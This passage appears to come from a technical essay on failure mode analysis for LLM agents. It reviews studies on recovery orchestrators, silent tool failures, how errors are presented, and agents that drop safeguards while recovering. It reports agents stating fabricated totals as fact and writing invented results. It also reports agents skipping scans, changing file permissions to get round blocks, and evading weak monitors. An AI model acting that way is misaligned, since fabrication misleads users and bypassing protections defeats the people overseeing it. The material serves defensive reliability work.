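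The AI-FMEA has 12 rows. The table below shows five of them in shortened form.

| Failure mode | Level | Causes | Signals | Controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drift | Component | New users, policies or documents | More errors on standard test cases | Monitor for drift; test again |
| Tool or environment failure | Component, loop | Timeouts; a changed interface | A jump in tool errors; longer runs | Health monitoring; cut off failing tools |
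| Bad memory | Loop | The agent stores everything and never resolves conflicts | The same unsupported claim keeps returning | Filter what enters memory; let old entries expire |
| Unsafe action | Loop, conduct | Vague instructions; too many permissions | The action does not fit the task | Minimal permissions; an independent check before acting; rollback |
| Information loss between agents | Network | Repeated summarizing | Important facts disappear at a handoff | Fixed formats; pass on the original source |

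This is a useful starting point for the cause and detection columns, but unlike an ordinary FMEA, it has no effects column and no ratings for severity, occurrence or detection. Its controls also combine prevention with recovery. Cutting off a failing tool, for example, protects the rest of the system but doesn't give the agent a way to finish the task.

Public collections of agent incidents cannot supply failure rates because they record what went wrong but not how much the agents were used. Pan and colleagues' data on self-driving cars in California show why usage matters. From December 2017 to November 2019, Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Zoox's rate per thousand miles was about seven times as high (0.593, against 0.083 for Waymo). For agents, the equivalent of mileage would be hours of work or the number of tool calls, and no public field record includes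 either.

They also warn against multiplying the failure probabilities of agents that share a model, because such agents often fail on the same cases. A second agent running on the same model may therefore add little as a checker.

*SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compiles a longer list of 36 failure modes from 55 earlier studies, grouped by the part of the agent or its surroundings where the problem occurs. Ten of the entries concern tools and interfaces, which AI-FMEA mostly covers in one row. The list separates an unavailable tool, a failed call and a bad output, which can need different responses. It also includes failures that no tool reports, such as an ambiguous goal. A music student who tells a tutoring agent "this is too slow" may mean the playback speed or the pace of the lessons, and the agent should ask which.

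Zhou and colleagues' longer list covers conduct less fully than AI-FMEA does. Its closest entry is "role violation", whereas AI-FMEA has rows for unsafe actions and for agents that break out of a test environment. An analyst could use the longer list as prompts for the tool rows and AI-FMEA for the conduct rows.

### An orchestrator that chooses the repair

An orchestrator is the part of the harness that runs the agent's steps in order. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) built one that works much like an FMEA with its response column filled in. They start from the premise that common recovery methods treat every failure alike. For example, a retry may fix a timeout, but it will not update an old document.

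After each step, the orchestrator looks for a signal of failure, such as a timeout or a missing field. A classifier infers the probable class of failure from the signal and the history of the task. Fixed rules then select a recovery action, starting with local repairs that use few resources. A verifier checks the result, and any rejection is treated as a new signal.

The table below shortens the rules. The last column matches each fault that the researchers injected in their experiments to the closest class.

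| Inferred class | Signal | Recovery actions | Injected faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool timeout or unavailable tool | Timeout; no such address; too many requests | Wait and retry; use an equivalent tool; plan around it | Timeout; unavailable tool |
| Bad arguments | Missing field; wrong type | Correct the call | Changed data format |
| Bad output | Empty or partial response | Ask for a corrected output; use another tool | Malformed output; partial response |
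| Wrong tool | Irrelevant output | Choose another tool | None |
| Stale context | Outdated documents | Search again; use another source | Stale context |
| Contradictory evidence | Two sources disagree | Check an independent source | Contradictory evidence |
| Unsupported answer | The verifier rejects it | Find evidence and rewrite the answer | Plausible wrong output, in a separate experiment |
| No progress | Repeated actions | Stop the loop; return to a checkpoint; call a person | None |

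Every action uses up part of a recovery budget. The budget has separate limits on retries, new plans, substitute tools, switches to a stronger model, time and cost:

remaining budget = previous budget − cost of the action

Suppose an agent may use two retries, one new plan and 60 seconds. A tool times out, and a retry takes 10 seconds and fails. A second retry, after a longer wait, takes 20 seconds and also fails. With no retries and 30 seconds left, the agent uses its one new plan to work around the tool. If that fails too, the orchestrator returns a partial answer that states what is missing, provided this is safe. Otherwise it stops or calls a person. Failed attempts count in full because the time and resources they used are gone. Parker Solar Probe's limit on processor changes also restricts recovery attempts, and a budget restrains the kind of retries that overloaded AWS's lease manager.

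### What the experiments found

Suresh Babu and Agrawal wrote 100 tasks for simulated tools, such as order lookup, document search and a calculator. They injected seven kinds of fault at rates from 0% to 50% per eligible step and compared the orchestrator with four simpler methods:

- *Static workflow:* follow a fixed sequence with no recovery.
- *Retry-only:* repeat the failed step.
- *ReAct-style:* alternate reasoning and action, with no diagnosis or explicit budget.
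- *Full replanning:* discard the attempt and make a new plan.

Each method ran every task at six fault rates with three random seeds, for 9,000 runs in total. The self-healing orchestrator completed 98.8% of its runs correctly, compared with 94.5% for retry-only, 94.1% for the ReAct-style method, 93.8% for full replanning and 70.1% for the static workflow. At the two highest fault rates, the orchestrator's lead over retry-only grew to more than ten percentage points (97.3% against 86.7%).

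A larger number of attempts could have explained the lead, so another experiment gave three of the methods equal budgets:

| Recovery attempts allowed | Self-healing | Retry-only | Full replanning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.0% | 85.3% | 88.2% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.3% |

Choosing the right recovery action helps most when the agent has few attempts. With five attempts, plain retrying is almost as good, and it needs fewer calls to tools and models. Diagnosis is therefore more useful when each attempt is slow or expensive, or when there is time for only one before harm occurs.

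Suresh Babu and Agrawal also removed parts of the orchestrator one at a time. Removing either the classifier or the targeted actions lowered success from 99.3% to 95.7%, and the two removals matched on every other reported measure. They probably show the same effect, since the classifier is useful only for choosing an action, and targeted actions depend on its classification. Removing the verifier made no difference here, because the injected faults usually produced visible errors.

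The verifier mattered in a separate experiment, in which tools returned plausible wrong values with no error. With it, the orchestrator completed every task and never returned a wrong answer undetected, a silent failure rate of 0.0%. Removing the verifier raised that rate to 17.6%, compared with 13.2% to 15.5% for the four simpler methods.

### Did the faults fit the policy?

The policy already had rows for the classes of all seven injected faults and of the plausible wrong values. The experiments therefore show that a matching response works better than a uniform one when the policy has a row for the failure. They provide little evidence about failures that fit no row or look like another class. Suresh Babu and Agrawal acknowledge that faults they designed themselves may favor their policy, and recommend that others build an independent test.

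The simulation is also a problem because the researchers' code determines which actions clear which faults. Retry-only completed 73.1% of the runs with stale context, probably because the simulator draws its faults again for each attempt. An outdated document would normally still be outdated on the second try. In the dependability taxonomy's terms, the redraw makes a solid fault behave like an elusive one. The experiment may therefore understate the benefit of targeted repair for persistent faults, even if the choice of faults overstates it elsewhere.

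The silent failure rate of 0.0% is the least useful result as a guide to practice. The verifier checked answers against each task's own success criteria, which gave it something close to the correct answers. When an agent adds up last month's revenue, there is no known total to check against.

In a small test with a live language model, all three recovery methods completed all their 30 runs. Self-healing and full replanning had the same recovery rate, 46.7%. The test shows that the orchestrator can work with a real model, but not that it works better than replanning.

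### Wrong results that look right

Other researchers have tested agents on silent failures, which the taxonomy calls unsignaled, without giving the agents an answer key. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. Each faulty run had one injected fault, either a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a corrupted value. Corrupted values had the right format but the wrong content, such as a number off by 20 to 60%.

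Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of runs with a corrupted value. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detect faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs in which the call had succeeded. Agents detected the three visible faults at almost identical rates, although these faults need different repairs. The agents seem to respond more to the error message than to the content of the result.

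Kraishan added an instruction to check every result, but this did not improve detection of corrupted values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6% in the two models tested. Models trained to reason at length before answering detected problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but recovered no more often.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) examines what agents tell the user after a fault. The four agents worked with real files, real databases and a local web server. In 2,100 runs with a planned fault, they gave the correct answer 19 to 68% of the time, depending on the model, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact 6 to 26% of the time. The rest were honest failures, in which the agent said the data were unavailable or gave no result.

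The kind of fault mattered more than the model:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial result | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and nothing in its reply looked like an error. The agent added up those rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. To confirm that the content of the reply caused such answers, Kaynar and colleagues kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned a misleading partial result, and in 16.0% when it reported that the data were unavailable.

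A monitor reduced fabrication much less than the orchestrator's verifier did. The monitor used code to check that the figures in an answer appeared in the tool outputs and to recalculate totals, and it used a stronger language model to watch for other problems. Overall, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. For partial results, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The stronger model stepped in only after a visible error, and a total calculated from half the rows doesn't look like an error because it is consistent with those rows.

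An FMEA row for this failure therefore needs a detector that uses information from outside the faulty result. The harness could count the month's rows in the database with a separate query and compare that count with the number of rows the agent received. The online shop used the same idea when it compared the number of load readings with the number of servers.

Written reasoning gave some protection. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the models from reasoning step by step before each action, fabrication by the same models rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Kraishan's finding about reasoning models, which seems to conflict with this, came from comparing separately trained models and judging detection only from what they wrote to the user. Neither result justifies relying on reasoning instead of a separate check.

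These studies, like the two discussed below, did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may fail less often. But silent failures also occur in everyday use. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studied a personal assistant that had run continuously since March 2026 with 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks. People reading the output caught about 70% of its silent failures, and most of the time the automated checks showed nothing wrong. In the most dangerous cases, the language model turned an error message into a fluent, plausible report. This was one system, studied by one researcher, but the result suggests that a passing test suite is weak evidence for a good detection rating.

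### How an error reaches the model

Even when an error is visible, what the agent does next depends on how the harness presents it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) compares three kinds of error that need different responses. The agent should repeat the call if a service is briefly unavailable, correct the call if an argument is empty, and stop and tell the user if the service refuses access.

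When the error appeared in the tool's reply, as it normally does, five of the six models in the first experiment repeated the call after a temporary failure in at most 37% of cases. When the harness instead put the error in a separate note with the user's request, the same five almost always acted correctly on temporary and correctable errors.

How the harness added the note also mattered, especially for two Llama models. One version deleted the failed call from the conversation and put the note in its place. With this version, the rate at which Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after permanent errors fell from 95% to 2%. When the harness kept the failed call and added the same note as a new message, the rate was 100%. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B had the same problem, and the new message fixed it too. The other models did about equally well on average with either version, although one did slightly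 worse with the new message.

Woo and colleagues then tested software that detects errors, classifies them and adds the note automatically. On a public set of tasks with injected faults, the success rate after explicit errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. The software brought no measurable gain on Kraishan's tasks.

This experiment also shows how hard it is to classify errors that someone else created. The researchers fixed their rules before seeing the public tasks. The rules gave correct guidance for 29.8% of the explicit errors, wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. When the software was instead given the type of every injected fault, success was another 17 to 19 points higher, even though it put its advice in the tool's reply, where advice had generally worked less well. A self-healing orchestrator would face the same difficulty with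 faults outside its own tests. Tool makers could reduce the difficulty by having each tool report the kind of failure in a standard field.

The response column should therefore specify the message the agent receives as well as the action it should take. In a small test, a data service denied a coding agent access. The agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the added note, but in only 7 runs without it, and in the other 5 it wrote a file of invented results.

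The row should also record whether the call is safe to repeat. A payment can time out after the money has moved, and a second attempt would then pay twice. Woo and colleagues advise limiting retry guidance to calls that only read data, have no further effect when repeated, or run on a system that removes duplicates. For any other call, the software should check whether the earlier attempt succeeded before retrying.

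### When recovery removes a safeguard

An obstacle that stops an agent may be a deliberate restriction rather than a fault. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions of a file the agents could not read, one model's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. This was a good repair because the researchers had injected the fault, but on a company's computer somebody may have blocked the file on purpose, and the same action would defeat a protection. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

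Ordinary tests can miss a missing protection because the task still succeeds without it. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 records from seven agent frameworks and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which tests passed even though security measures were missing.

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happens during recovery. In its main example, an agent must scan a report for sensitive information and confirm that it has permission before uploading the report to an outside service. If the scanner is down, the agent may switch to another upload tool and send the report without a scan. The user gets what they asked for, and nothing in the result shows that the scan was skipped.

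The researchers tested seven models on 12 kinds of task, which involved editing files after making a backup, uploading files after a scan, and querying databases after an access check. When they made the protective service fail, agents then dropped a protection in 41 of 249 runs. When they injected faults at random, this happened in 9 of 247 runs, partly because those faults reached the protective service less often. In 39 of the 50 cases, the agent still completed the task, so a test that measured only completion would have counted those runs as successes.

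Recovery was not the only cause of unprotected actions, since agents also skipped a protection in 33.5% of the runs without any injected fault. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but only because it had usually skipped the protection from the start, as it did in 25 of its 36 runs with a targeted fault. A team therefore needs to measure unprotected actions with and without faults before attributing them to recovery.

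Telling the agent that the protection was missing was not enough either. In a second experiment, the system gave some agents signed evidence that the check had not succeeded. In 68 runs, the agent took the unprotected action despite receiving this evidence.

### A column for protections

The usual columns of an FMEA do not prevent this. A row for the broken scanner might give "use another tool" as the response, and an agent that uploads the report without a scan would be following that instruction. The table needs another column listing the protections that must still hold after recovery. The rows below include this column for the three kinds of task in the experiment.

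| Failure mode | Recovery that drops the protection | Acceptable recovery | What must still hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The scanner is down before an upload | Upload with a different tool | Use another scanner, or stop and ask | A scan has cleared this exact version of the file, and the agent has permission to send it to this destination |
| The backup service fails before an edit | Edit the file, then copy it | Copy the original with another tool, then edit | An identical copy of the original exists before the edit |
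| The access check fails before a database query | Query the full table | Query a view that contains only permitted data | The query can reach only the rows and columns the user may see |

The new column describes a condition without prescribing a tool, so the agent can still find another route. It corresponds to the conditions that must remain true in Wang and colleagues' task specification. Under the Department of Defense rule for safety devices, the broken scanner's severity should be rated as if the report contained sensitive information.

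The agent should not judge whether the condition holds. Ma and colleagues built software that checks it immediately before each sensitive action. A scan counts only for the exact file contents it examined, so editing the file afterward invalidates the scan. In an experiment with 864 planned runs, agents lost a protection 97 times without this software and never in the 576 runs with it. Correctly built software of this kind should prevent every such loss for the actions it covers, so the result mainly confirms that the software worked in these tests.

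Blocking unsafe actions can leave the agent stuck. When the protective service was failing, GPT-4o mini completed only 9 of 35 tasks if the software only refused unsafe actions. It completed 21 of 33 when the software also told it which conditions were missing and how to meet them. The acceptable recovery in the table therefore matters as much as the prohibition, although stopping is right if no safe route exists.

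An agent can also lose permission between planning an action and taking it. In scripted tests, Ma and colleagues withdrew or changed an agent's authorization after the software gate had approved its plan. The original version of the gate allowed all 112 of the resulting actions, much as AWS's Enactor installed an old plan after checking its age only once. A version that rechecked authorization at the moment of action rejected all 112. Both versions protect only the tools that engineers have connected to the gate, so an upload tool that bypasses it is a separate failure mode and needs its own row in the FMEA table.
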